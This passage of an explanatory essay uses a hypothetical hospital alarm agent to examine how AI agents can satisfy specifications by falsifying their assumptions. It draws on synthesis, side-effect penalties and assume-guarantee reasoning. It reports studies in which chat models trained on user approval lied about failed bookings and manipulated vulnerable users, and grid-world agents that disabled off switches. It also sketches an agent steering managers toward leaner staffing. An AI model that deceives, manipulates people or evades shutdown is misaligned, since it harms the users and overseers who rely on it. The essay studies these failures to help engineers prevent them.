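In later work on language models, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy setting where only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, it learned to recognise those users and encourage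 their harmful impulses while behaving properly with the rest.

Another language model played the users, so we can't tell from these results how often real feedback would have the same effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also relied on simulated feedback, notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Nurses can do that when a message contradicts what they see at the bedside, but a manager reading a summary of last month's shifts has less to check it against.

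Retraining can feed an agent's effects on people back into its training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that change what they predict, describes how data can drift when developers collect it from the people who rely on the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines a related loop in which language models learn from people's preferences while influencing them. If the hospital retrained the ward agent on last year's responses, the agent would learn from nurses whose habits it had already changed, and the new habits would look normal for the ward.

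### The ward's answers

With the specification and scoring described so far, the table looks like this.

| Assumption | Who vouches | What could make it false | Does the score reward that? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: the ward is quiet enough for a nurse on duty to hear the buzzer | Alarm technician | Many messages, each with a chime | No, but it can be a side effect | Changed by behaviour S permits |
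| Human: a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time | Head nurse | High thresholds, needless buzzing, or a message that the buzzer is faulty | No, but it can be a side effect | Changed by behaviour S permits |
| Institutional: a staffing rule keeps a nurse on duty at all hours | Hospital manager | Repeated, well-argued proposals for leaner rotas | Yes, through the wage bill | Unknown |

The first two entries follow from gaps in S, which does not limit messages or needless buzzing. The third is unknown because the engineers have no safe limit on lean rotas to write into S. The third assumption still deserves the most attention because it is the only one whose failure would raise the agent's score. Its entry also depends on where the rule comes from. Burkin notes that business rules often originate in legislation, and if the law required a nurse at all hours, the managers could not repeal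 the rule, though they might still break it.

Watching the managers may not settle the question. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. They prove that if the person misreads outcomes at a fixed rate, their choices look exactly like those of someone who reads outcomes correctly in different circumstances. Suppose a night nurse proves necessary on half of all nights, but a manager registers only 60% of those nights. The manager will act like someone who registers every such night on a ward where a night nurse is necessary on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of nights, provided the manager discounts the alternatives in the same way. We cannot tell which is the case from a record of the rotas the manager chose.

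Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes tell the two apart by intervening, for example by making an option fail several times in a row. This works when people discount evidence against what they already believe, but it would not work on this manager, who sees failures accurately and misses successes. The observer in the model sees only choices, but the hospital can also compare its records of busy nights with what the manager remembers and check whether the agent's summaries left any of those nights out.

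### When to sort again

The table describes one agent with one set of tools. Suppose the hospital later lets the agent lower the buzzer's volume at night so that patients can sleep. The nurse might then hear nothing even in a quiet ward, so the engineers would have to rewrite the physical assumption as well as reclassify it. Adding a fifth means of acting to four also raises the number of possible combinations of two or more from 11 to 26.

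The answers can change even if the tools stay the same. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators. A hospital that had classified the staffing rule as beyond the agent's reach on that evidence would now have to reclassify it. In their experiments, AI systems free to write at full length and speed were also 4.2 points more persuasive than systems limited to human length and speed, so a hospital that lifts a cap on message length should review the table even if it keeps the same model.

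Trials of a weaker version are poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. In the simulated news service, an engineer who had tested only recommenders below 60% accuracy would have concluded that population-based training reduced the shift. The engineers should also sort the assumptions again when someone changes the score or how the supplier selects versions, since Krueger and colleagues obtained new behaviour from selection alone.

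### How a missed pathway shows itself

Since R follows from W and S, if R fails while the agent meets S, some statement in W was false. The same reasoning applies to a single late response, even though it doesn't breach the 90% requirement. If the agent sounded the buzzer as specified and no nurse came in time, investigators can count the case towards *a* (noise), *b* (no response) or *c* (nobody on duty). A missed pathway shows up as a rise in one of these shares that nothing in the table explains. For example, *b* might rise even though false alarms are rare, perhaps because of something in the messages.

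*From Failure to Alignment* also uses failures as counterexamples that expose missing assumptions. The paper describes a search of simulated road scenes for cases in which an automated braking system failed. The system missed small child pedestrians and struggled in bad weather. The paper separates valid failures from those outside the intended operating conditions, such as failures in extreme fog, and treats the second group as a sign that those conditions need to be stated more clearly.

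This filter makes sense for a car, which doesn't create fog, but on the ward it could discard the most important evidence. An arrest missed because of noise would count as outside the intended conditions, even if the agent's own chimes had made the noise. Before setting a case aside, investigators should therefore ask what the agent did in the weeks before the failure. *From Failure to Alignment* also doesn't claim to find every failure, since its search covers only the conditions that someone has thought to describe.

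Because arrests are rare, the hospital will learn sooner from how nurses respond to all alarms, including false ones. It should look at each shift separately, because an overall average can hide problems on one shift. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated their manipulative models no worse than the originals, and a model that mistreats 2% of users will look fine on average. Suppose a quarter of the ward's arrests happen at night, and nurses fail to respond in time to 20% of those but to only 2% of the rest. If nothing else goes wrong, the overall failure rate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%. The ward meets its 90% requirement even though one in five night-time arrests goes without a timely response.

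## Checking that the agent cannot meet its specification by breaking its assumptions

Suppose a hospital promises only that a nurse will respond to an arrest in time *whenever a nurse is on duty*. On a ward where nurses miss one in five night-time arrests, an agent could improve the hospital's record on this promise by proposing a rota with no nurses at night. The overall failure rate is 6.5% under the current rota, so the hospital keeps its promise in 93.5% of arrests. With no nurses at night, the promise covers only the three quarters of arrests that happen at other times, and the hospital keeps it in 98% of those. But the share of all arrests that get a timely response falls from 93.5% to 0.75 × 98% = 73.5%.

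The promise has the form "if W, then R", which is false only when W is true and R is false. The machine can therefore make it true either by bringing about R or by making W false. Logicians call a conditional *vacuously* true when its "if" part is false. *Assumption falsification* means that the machine itself makes W false.

The correctness argument W, S ⊢ R has the same weakness. The derivation is still valid on a ward with no nurses, but one of its premises is false there, so it doesn't show that R holds. By sorting the assumptions into four classes, the engineers can see which ones the agent might break, but they also need to prove that an agent that meets S won't break those assumptions.

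### What Gunter and colleagues ask engineers to prove

*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, the paper with the patient monitor example, lists several proof obligations, which are statements engineers must prove before they can rely on their argument. Its model is called WRSPM, for world, requirements, specification, program and machine.

In the formulas, *e* stands for phenomena the world controls and *s* for phenomena the system controls. The subscript h marks those hidden from the other side, and v marks those visible to it, so the nurse belongs to eₕ and the buzzer to sᵥ. We can read each symbol as a complete history of the phenomena it stands for.

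Three of the obligations concern W and S:

- Formula 2: ∃e ∃s. W. There is at least one possible history in which all the domain assumptions are true.
- Formula 4: ∀e ∀s. (W ∧ S ⇒ R). In every history in which the domain assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement is true.
- Formula 5: ∀eᵥ. (∃eₕ ∃sᵥ. W) ⇒ [(∃sᵥ. S) ∧ (∀sᵥ. S ⇒ ∃eₕ. W)]. Take any history of what the machine can detect that is compatible with W. The machine must have some response that meets S, and every response that meets S must leave W possible.

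The programmers owe a separate proof that their program, running on its machine, meets S.

Suppose the ward's managers have started to adopt every rota the agent proposes. The engineers add to W the fact that staffing follows the agent's latest rota. S covers the buzzer and the thresholds but places no limits on rotas.

Formula 2 holds because everything in W can be true together if the agent proposes a full rota. Formula 4 also holds. In a history with an empty ward, the assumption that a nurse is on duty at all hours is false, so W is false and the formula is trivially true for that history.

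Formula 5 fails because S permits the agent to propose a rota with nobody on it at night. W is true only if staffing follows that rota and a nurse is on duty at all hours. No arrangement of nurses achieves both, so no choice of eₕ makes W true. An engineer who checked only the first two formulas would have approved the agent.

Gunter and colleagues warn that this consistency condition is sometimes too strong, as in the zoo turnstile example. W includes the fact that nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. A history in which a visitor pushes without having paid is compatible with W, since the barrier might have been unlocked at the time. However, S requires the machine to keep the barrier locked until someone pays, so the visitor would be pushing a locked barrier, which contradicts W. The turnstile therefore fails formula 5, even though it is meant to keep that visitor out.

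The problem with formula 5 is that it fixes the visitors' actions before taking the machine's into account. In practice, the visitors and the machine take turns, and a visitor who finds the barrier locked can't push it. A better test is whether, after the machine has acted, events can still unfold so that W stays true. This is possible at the zoo but not on the ward with automatic rotas.

### Controllers that win by refusing to act

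Researchers in *reactive synthesis* have studied this question closely. They generate a controller from its specification rather than writing one and then proving it correct. An algorithm takes a list of assumptions about the environment and a list of guarantees, and builds a controller that makes "assumptions → guarantees" true whatever the environment does. It treats the task as a game in which the system and the environment take turns. The algorithm has no information about the engineers' intentions beyond the formula, so any loophole in the formula can end up in the controller.

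Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that none of the players gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes. Their simplest formal example has an environment that sends requests and a system that answers with grants. The engineers assume that requests never stop coming for good, and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before it sends another. The system must grant every request at the next time step. With *r* for a request and *g* for a grant, the specification is:

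(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r until g))) → G(r → X g)

G means "at every step", F means "at some later step" and X means "at the next step". The "until" doesn't imply that a grant ever comes.

The system can satisfy this formula by never granting anything. The environment sends its first request and gets no answer. If it sends another, it breaks the assumption that it waits for an answer. If it keeps waiting forever, it breaks the assumption that requests never stop. Either way, one of the assumptions is false, so the implication is true.

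One remedy is to change the rules about who may fail first, which depends on the difference between safety and liveness properties. A *safety* property forbids something, such as two green lights at once, so any failure happens at a definite moment. A *liveness* property requires something to happen eventually. No finite record can show that it has failed, because the event might still happen.

Under *strict implication*, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rule is part of synthesis for GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), a class of formulas simple enough for fast algorithms. A system that ignores the first request breaks its guarantee one step later, before the environment has broken any assumption, so it violates the rule. But Bloem and colleagues show that if the guarantee requires a grant "eventually"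 rather than at the next step, the system can again refuse forever, because it never reaches a point where it has broken its guarantee before the environment breaks an assumption.

Strict implication wouldn't protect the ward either, even though "in time" sets a definite limit. An agent that removes all the nurses from a shift breaks the assumption before any cardiac arrest goes unanswered, and strict implication requires nothing of the agent after that.

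### The robot that blocks the maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example in which a standard tool produced a controller that meets its specification by breaking its assumptions. Two robots share a maze with two rows and three columns. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. The robots move one cell at a time and cannot occupy the same cell.

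The engineers want a strategy that keeps returning the first robot to the upper left and lower right corners. They assume that the second robot will keep returning to the other two corners. In one sensible strategy, the first robot waits until the second has passed through the middle and reached its corner, and then crosses the middle.

The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy for this problem. If the second robot moves up through the middle, the first robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there for ever. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first parks in the middle column for ever. In both cases the second robot can't keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption is false and the first robot has met its specification without doing its rounds.

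The tool's standard algorithm ranks positions by how close they are to a win. A position counts as winning if the robot can either force its way to its goal or keep the other robot from ever reaching its own goal, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Tests for controllers and tests for assumptions

*Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) bases its synthesis method on Jackson's distinction between the machine and the world, and defines two tests for a controller.

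A controller is *best-effort* if, whenever it reaches a point after which the assumptions can no longer hold, no other controller that solves the problem could have reached the same point and left them possible. A controller is *assumption-preserving* if, whenever it reaches such a point, the environment could not have met the assumptions from there while still respecting the safety rules, even without the controller. Every assumption-preserving controller is also best-effort.

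Suppose a ward agent can either run the ward as intended or send messages that persuade the nurses to work from an office where nobody can hear the buzzer, and then propose empty rotas. If it takes the second course, then once the nurses have moved, it can keep the promise to respond "whenever a nurse is on duty" only by having no nurse on duty. Any other agent in this position would also have to keep nurses off duty to keep the promise, so this agent counts as best-effort. It isn't assumption-preserving, because without its rotas the nurses could still have been on duty. D'Ippolito and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which a controller may make a first move that leaves it unable to achieve its goals and then has to suppress the event it assumed would recur.

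The stricter test is meant to ensure that a controller never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions. Its definition doesn't quite achieve this, because at each point it considers only what can happen from then on. Suppose one of the agent's messages led the managers to abolish the night post irreversibly. The environment could not meet the assumptions after that, with or without the agent. The agent would still pass, because it had a better option only at the start.

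(*Best-effort* has another meaning in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025). There, a strategy is best-effort if no other strategy achieves the goal against a strictly larger set of environment strategies. That doesn't require it to leave any assumption intact.)

Engineers can also test the assumptions before building a controller. D'Ippolito and colleagues call assumptions *compatible* with the environment if, from every state in the model, no controller could force them to fail. They show that when the assumptions are compatible, every controller that solves the problem is best-effort and assumption-preserving. Their synthesis algorithm runs without checking compatibility. The manual for their tool MTSA, *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, describes compatibility as desirable and gives a separate command for testing it.

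Their own main example fails the test. In it, a factory robot arm carries two types of product between tools, and the assumption is that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, the researchers let each finished product return to the in-tray as a raw one. Raw products then keep arriving only if the arm keeps finishing them, so an arm that does nothing satisfies the specification by breaking the assumption. The researchers suggest assuming instead that whenever a product reaches the out-tray, the environment eventually puts it back on the in-tray. This is the same kind of change as replacing "nurses respond" with "nurses respond as long as the agent keeps false alarms rare".

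Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) argued in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* that an assumption should constrain only the environment, by which they meant that some environment could satisfy it without restricting what the system does. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) made this part of the definition in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, where a formula counts as an environment assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. The request-and-grant assumptions do not meet this condition, because if the system never grants anything, no environment can both keep sending requests and wait for a grant after each one.

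Aminof and colleagues also prove that, once an assumption passes the check, some agent strategy achieves the goal against every environment that enforces the assumption if and only if some strategy makes the plain implication true. Engineers can therefore keep using existing algorithms for the implication. For formulas in linear temporal logic, the language of G, F and X, the check itself is complete for doubly exponential time, so its worst-case running time can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length *n*. For *n* = 5, that is already more than 4 billion.

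On the ward, the staffing assumption passes the check if the managers can refuse rotas, because they can ensure it holds by refusing every rota with a gap. It fails if the agent's rotas take effect automatically.

Bloem and colleagues call compatibility a rather strong condition. In the maze, for example, the first robot can always block the second, so the assumption about the second robot is incompatible with the environment, even though the maze has a sensible solution. Like the unconditional reading of "indicative", compatibility rules out even assumptions that a well-behaved agent would not break.

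### Keeping the assumptions possible

Majumdar and colleagues define a condition between these extremes. They call a strategy *non-conflicting* if, after every finite history it can produce, the environment can still continue in a way that meets its liveness assumptions. The first robot may pass through the second robot's corners, and even wait in them, but it can't stay there for ever. This condition also closes the gap in the definition of assumption-preserving, because an agent that did irreversible damage would reach a history after which the environment could no longer meet those assumptions.

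Engineers can't add non-conflictingness to a specification as another formula in linear temporal logic, because such a formula is true or false of a single history, and non-conflictingness depends on which other histories were still possible at each point. Records of what happened also can't show whether an agent met the requirement. Two wards could have identical logs for a month, showing nobody on duty at night, even though managers in the first ward read and approved each rota while rotas in the second took effect automatically. The agent left the managers able to keep the staffing rule only in the first ward.

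The researchers therefore changed the algorithm. The standard one builds up a set of winning positions and includes a position in three cases:

1. The position meets a guarantee, and the system can force the game to stay among the winning positions.
2. The system can force the next move into a position that the algorithm has already added.
3. The system can force the game to stay away from the positions that the assumption says the environment will visit.

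The third case is needed so that the first robot can wait when the second is slow to reach its corner. But it also lets the first robot keep the second from ever reaching that corner.

The new algorithm narrows the third case. Waiting counts only if some possible next move, by either side, leads closer to a guarantee and the system can meanwhile keep the game inside the set. The controller must also choose moves that lead closer to the guarantee on each of its turns, which rules out a robot that sits in a corner forever.

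In each case, the algorithm does a fixed-point calculation, which it repeats until the set stops changing. The standard algorithm nests three of these calculations and the new one nests four. Despite the extra level, the number of steps for both algorithms grows with the square of the number of positions, multiplied by the number of assumptions and the number of guarantees.

The proof also requires that every history that meets the guarantees meets the assumptions. Otherwise the system might repeat a loop that meets its guarantees but never lets the environment meet the assumptions. Engineers can test for this condition, and if the test fails, they can add the missing assumptions to the guarantees. The first robot then has to make sure the second robot reaches its corners.

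This table compares the two algorithms on larger mazes. In every maze listed, the standard algorithm returned a strategy that blocked the other robot.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per robot | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

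Most of the difference in size comes from the blocking. In a version of the 3 × 20 maze where the second robot could jump over the first, blocking no longer worked, and the standard algorithm's controller needed 3,926 states while the new algorithm's needed 6,000. A controller has to keep track of much more to take turns with another robot than to block it. This suggests that any search that favours simple controllers will tend to find ones that break assumptions.

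### When an assumption fails anyway

A controller can also exploit an assumption that has failed for some other reason. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the implication is true whatever the system does next, so a synthesized controller may then serve none of them. An agent required only to satisfy "if W, then R" could likewise stop sounding the buzzer on a night when the nurse had called in sick, even if a doctor down the corridor would have heard it. The ward's S prevents this because it requires the buzzer to sound whether or not W is true.

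*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) addresses both problems together. Its example is a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. The robot could meet this specification by standing next to a door forever to keep it shut. It could also stop cleaning once a single door stays shut.

They prevent the first by allowing only *graceful* strategies, which always leave the environment able to meet all the assumptions. They prevent the second by computing in advance a graceful strategy for every subset of the assumptions. Each strategy meets as many guarantees as possible if only that subset holds. Three assumptions require eight strategies, and ten require 1,024. While the robot runs, a monitor for each door estimates how likely the door is to keep opening, and the robot picks among its strategies at random, with probabilities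 based on those estimates. The researchers prove that the robot eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that do keep opening. This can take exponentially long in theory, but it took a few hundred time steps in their tests.

The proof requires that each door that keeps opening does so within some bounded time, and that the robot's choice among graceful strategies does not affect which doors keep opening. In the terms used for the ward, the second condition is that the assumptions are indicative relative to the set of graceful behaviours. This is reasonable for doors but not for nurses. An agent that keeps its thresholds near the top of the approved range is graceful, because the nurses can still respond to every alarm, but they may give up anyway. Whether they keep responding then depends on which graceful strategy the agent chose, so the proof no longer applies.

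### When W and S rest on each other

So far S has not depended on the nurses. But suppose S also limits the number of needless alarms in each shift, and the agent can stay within the limit only if nurses mark false alarms as false, so that it can adjust its thresholds. The nurses, for their part, respond and mark alarms only if the agent has not worn them down. The argument then runs in a circle, but it can still be sound if both sides follow rules like these:

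- The agent stays within the limit in a shift if the nurses did their part in every earlier shift.
- The nurses do their part in a shift if the agent stayed within the limit in every earlier shift.

Both sides behave in the first shift, because there are no earlier shifts. If either side failed later, there would be a first shift in which one did. Both sides would have behaved in every shift before it, so by the two rules both would behave in that shift too. This is a contradiction, so neither side ever fails.

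This works because both properties are safety properties, so any failure must first occur at a specific moment, and because each side relies only on what the other did in earlier shifts. If the rules referred to the *same* shift instead, both sides could fail together in the first shift without breaking either rule.

Engineers call this circular *assume-guarantee reasoning*. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts in which a component may assume one property and must guarantee another, both at every time step. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) includes a proof about two connected subsystems that traces a failure in one back to an earlier failure in the other.

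The ward's version is fragile because one bad shift permanently ends both guarantees. If the nurses fail in one shift for an outside reason, such as a flu outbreak, the agent's rule no longer applies in any later shift. Once the agent has failed too, the nurses' rule no longer applies either.

These two liveness rules would not guarantee that the hospital recovers: the nurses will eventually start responding again if the agent eventually brings needless alarms back within the limit, and the agent will eventually do that if the nurses eventually start responding. If each side waits for the other, nothing ever changes, yet both rules hold because neither condition is ever met. In symbols, F a → F b and F b → F a are both true when neither *a* nor *b* ever happens. The earlier proof fails here because there is no first moment at which anything goes wrong.

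To end the standoff, one side has to act without waiting for the other. For example, S could require the agent to return to the lowest approved thresholds within a day of any bad shift, whatever the nurses do. When engineers build both components, they can use *assume-guarantee synthesis*, one of the methods that Bloem and colleagues review. It requires each component to meet its own goal with any partner that meets the partner's goal, and it rules out the standoff by also requiring the two to meet both goals together.

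### Where the checks stop

The synthesis algorithms work on a finite graph that lists every state and every move. The factory model had more than 2,000 states and took three seconds to solve. But the ward agent writes free text, and there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages even with a 1,000-word vocabulary. Engineers would have to group messages into a few kinds, such as those that propose a rota and those that call a device faulty. The proof would then hold only if every message in a group had the same effect on the staff.

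The checks also protect only the assumptions that someone has written down. Majumdar and colleagues' robot has to leave the other robot's two corners reachable, but it could still block a third cell that the engineers forgot to mention. (Penalties on side effects are one attempt to cover changes that nobody listed.)

Even the assumptions on the list may describe the world poorly. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, a preprint, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn that engineers may write assumptions mainly to make synthesis succeed. They discuss an arbiter that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. A third party can lock the connection, and the arbiter must not grant access while it is locked. To make the problem solvable, the specification assumes that the connection is never locked. Once someone locks it, the arbiter no longer has to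 meet any of its guarantees.

They point out that weaker assumptions would have been enough. One is that the connection always becomes unlocked again eventually. Another is that it is unlocked whenever the arbiter has granted access. The second involves the arbiter's own grants, so engineers would have to check again that the arbiter can't break it.

There is no general rule for choosing the right assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a system that must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything immediately after a "cancel" signal. Such a system is impossible to build, because the environment can send "cancel" for ever. Assuming that "cancel" never comes makes the system possible to build, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. They find infinitely many weaker assumptions that also work, and show that in some cases there is no single weakest one.

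Non-conflictingness also requires only that the assumptions remain possible to satisfy. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this presumes a "maximally flexible" environment. In their maze, the second robot might need to return to the lower left corner to recharge before going to the upper right. The first robot's strategy could keep it from recharging while still leaving a path open in the model. Similarly, an agent that sounds 100 false alarms in a night leaves the nurses' response possible, because they could in principle answer the hundredth as promptly as the first.

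The same is true of the staffing rule. Suppose the managers are free to refuse any rota that leaves the ward without a nurse, and they refuse each one with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance that they refuse 20 such rotas in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agent would pass the check all 20 times, because the managers would be able to refuse each one.

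## Turning a changeable fact into a requirement on the agent

The checks on the agent's assumptions require only that the nurses *could* respond, so the engineers may want to protect the response more directly. They can take "a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time" out of the domain assumptions and make it a requirement on the agent. This changes the statement from indicative to optative, and the engineers still have to derive rules for the agent's own behaviour from it.

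They could word the duty in at least three ways:

- *Keep it true.* The agent must see to it that nurses respond to alarms.
- *Do not make it false.* The agent must not cause nurses to stop responding.
- *Have no incentive to affect it.* The agent must gain nothing by changing whether nurses respond.

### Keep it true

This wording is the closest to what the hospital wants, and an agent that fulfilled it would let the engineers rely on their original statement again. In practice, the hospital would probably score the agent on the share of alarms that nurses answer in time, so the agent could raise its score by making nurses more willing to respond.

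Some ways of doing so are welcome, such as sounding fewer false alarms. But the agent could also describe every alarm as a likely death, report slow nurses to the manager, or urge a nurse with flu to come in. Any of these might raise the score, and none breaks the rule. The agent now has a reason to manage the nurses, and the hospital would have to think of each objectionable method to forbid it.

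A more carefully written score may not help. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs and preferences. The nurses' attitude to the buzzer is similar. The hospital doesn't want them to abandon other patients every time it sounds, but it is hard to specify how sceptical a good nurse should be.

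The hospital might instead limit how much influence the agent can have. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that sends one message per round to someone who repeatedly faces the same choice between two options. The adviser earns a bonus for approval and can give up some of its payoff to build influence, measured from 0 to 1. It builds more influence the more it values future rounds, stopping at 1/3 with a discount factor of 0.6 and at 8/9 with 0.9. A cap that still allows the adviser to build some influence doesn't remove its incentive to do so. By the same reasoning, a limit on messages per shift could slow the ward agent down without changing what it stands to gain.

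### Do not make it false

Researchers usually implement this wording as a penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s⁺; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The function d measures how much the resulting state s⁺ differs from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight given to that difference. With a suitable β, an agent won't break a vase to save a few steps but will break eggs to make an omelette. An absolute ban on irreversible actions would also prevent it from making the omelette.

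The simplest choice of d measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. On the ward, an agent that had permanently lost one nurse's trust would get no further penalty for losing everyone's.

*Relative reachability* avoids this by considering every state that the agent might want to reach:

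d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x. If the quickest route from s to x is certain to take N steps, reach(s, x) is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has reachability 0.9 and a state three steps away has 0.729. An action that lengthens the route to a state from one step to three therefore adds 0.171/n to the penalty. Because of the maximum with zero, making a state harder to reach raises the penalty, but making one easier to reach doesn't lower it.

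Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose *attainable utility preservation*, which measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could expect to collect from then on if it took action *a* now. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are:

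Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The denominator scales the penalty, and λ sets its weight. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal the designers really care about, because an action that damages many goals will probably damage that one as well. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious.

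This penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that hid from its designers to avoid being shut down would be better able to pursue almost any goal, so it would incur no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found this effect in a grid world with an off switch. When they measured changes against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change did not. The disadvantage of penalising any change is that the agent is also penalised for improvements.

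### Choosing what to compare with

Suppose nurses respond to 98% of alarms when the agent starts work. Over the winter, illness spreads among the staff, which would have lowered the rate to 85% even if the hospital had kept its old patient monitor. The agent's needless alarms lower it further, to 81%. The size of the penalty depends on whether the baseline is the starting rate of 98% or the 85% expected with the old monitor.

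| Baseline | What the engineers compare with | Charge to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The rate when the agent started | 0.98 − 0.81 = 0.17 |
| Inaction | The rate if the agent had never acted | 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04 |
| Stepwise inaction | The rate if the agent had skipped only its latest action | 0.04 in total, divided among the actions that caused the fall |

**Starting state.** Illness accounts for 0.13 of the 0.17. The agent can reduce this part of the penalty by interfering with a change it didn't cause, for instance by pressing sick nurses to work. Krakovna and colleagues showed such interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline, it learned to take the dish off the belt under both relative reachability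 and attainable utility preservation, because the customer eating the dish would be an irreversible change.

**Inaction.** The penalty of 0.04 is fair, but this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another of their tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Suppose the ward agent raises the response rate from 85% to 90% by cutting false alarms, and the hospital rewards it once for the improvement. A penalty on any change then subtracts 0.05 in every period that the improvement lasts. The agent could end the penalty by bringing the false alarms back.

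Under the **stepwise inaction** baseline, each action is penalized only once, so undoing a good result does not reduce the penalty. Suppose the agent lowers the response rate by two points in each of the first two weeks and the rate then stays there. Over ten weeks, the total penalty is 0.02 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.38 under the inaction baseline and 0.04 under the stepwise baseline. The stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and vase failures when combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility preservation.

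However, a comparison made immediately after each action misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that disables its off switch just before a shutdown. The one-step comparison gives this a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for their discount factor of 0.996. The remedy is to project two futures, one with the action and one without it, and have the agent do nothing more in either. The projection has to be long enough to capture the delayed effects. If nurses take a month to form a habit, a one-week projection will miss most of the damage.

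Engineers also have to decide what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on a winding road will crash if the agent does nothing, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it. The ward agent has replaced the old monitor, so if it did nothing, no buzzer would sound and there would be no response rate to compare. The 85% figure therefore assumes the old monitor. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats the baseline as what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, and leaves designers to choose it. In a 2021 blog post discussed in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy instead measures performance against an agent that always delegates to a human. On the ward, that agent would refer every threshold and message to a clinician.

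Even with a perfect baseline, an agent that obeys this wording may not give the hospital what it requires. Illness alone lowers the response rate to 85%, so the ward would miss its 90% target even if the agent did nothing wrong. The engineers also need to know that, without the agent, nurses would answer at least 94% of arrest alarms under the old monitor. If the agent lowers that rate by at most four points, nurses still answer at least 90%, which meets the requirement as long as the ward is never too loud and a nurse is always on duty. The 94% figure can go into W because it describes what would have happened if this agent had never acted, which the agent can't change.

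### Side-effect penalties on current systems

The grid-world experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states, which nobody could compute for a hospital. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) called the early results promising for some types of side effect but said that important challenges remained. The choice of baseline has changed little since then. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, for much the same reasons Turner and colleagues gave. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation to current language models and report fewer violations, but they must assume that some baseline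 action is always harmless.

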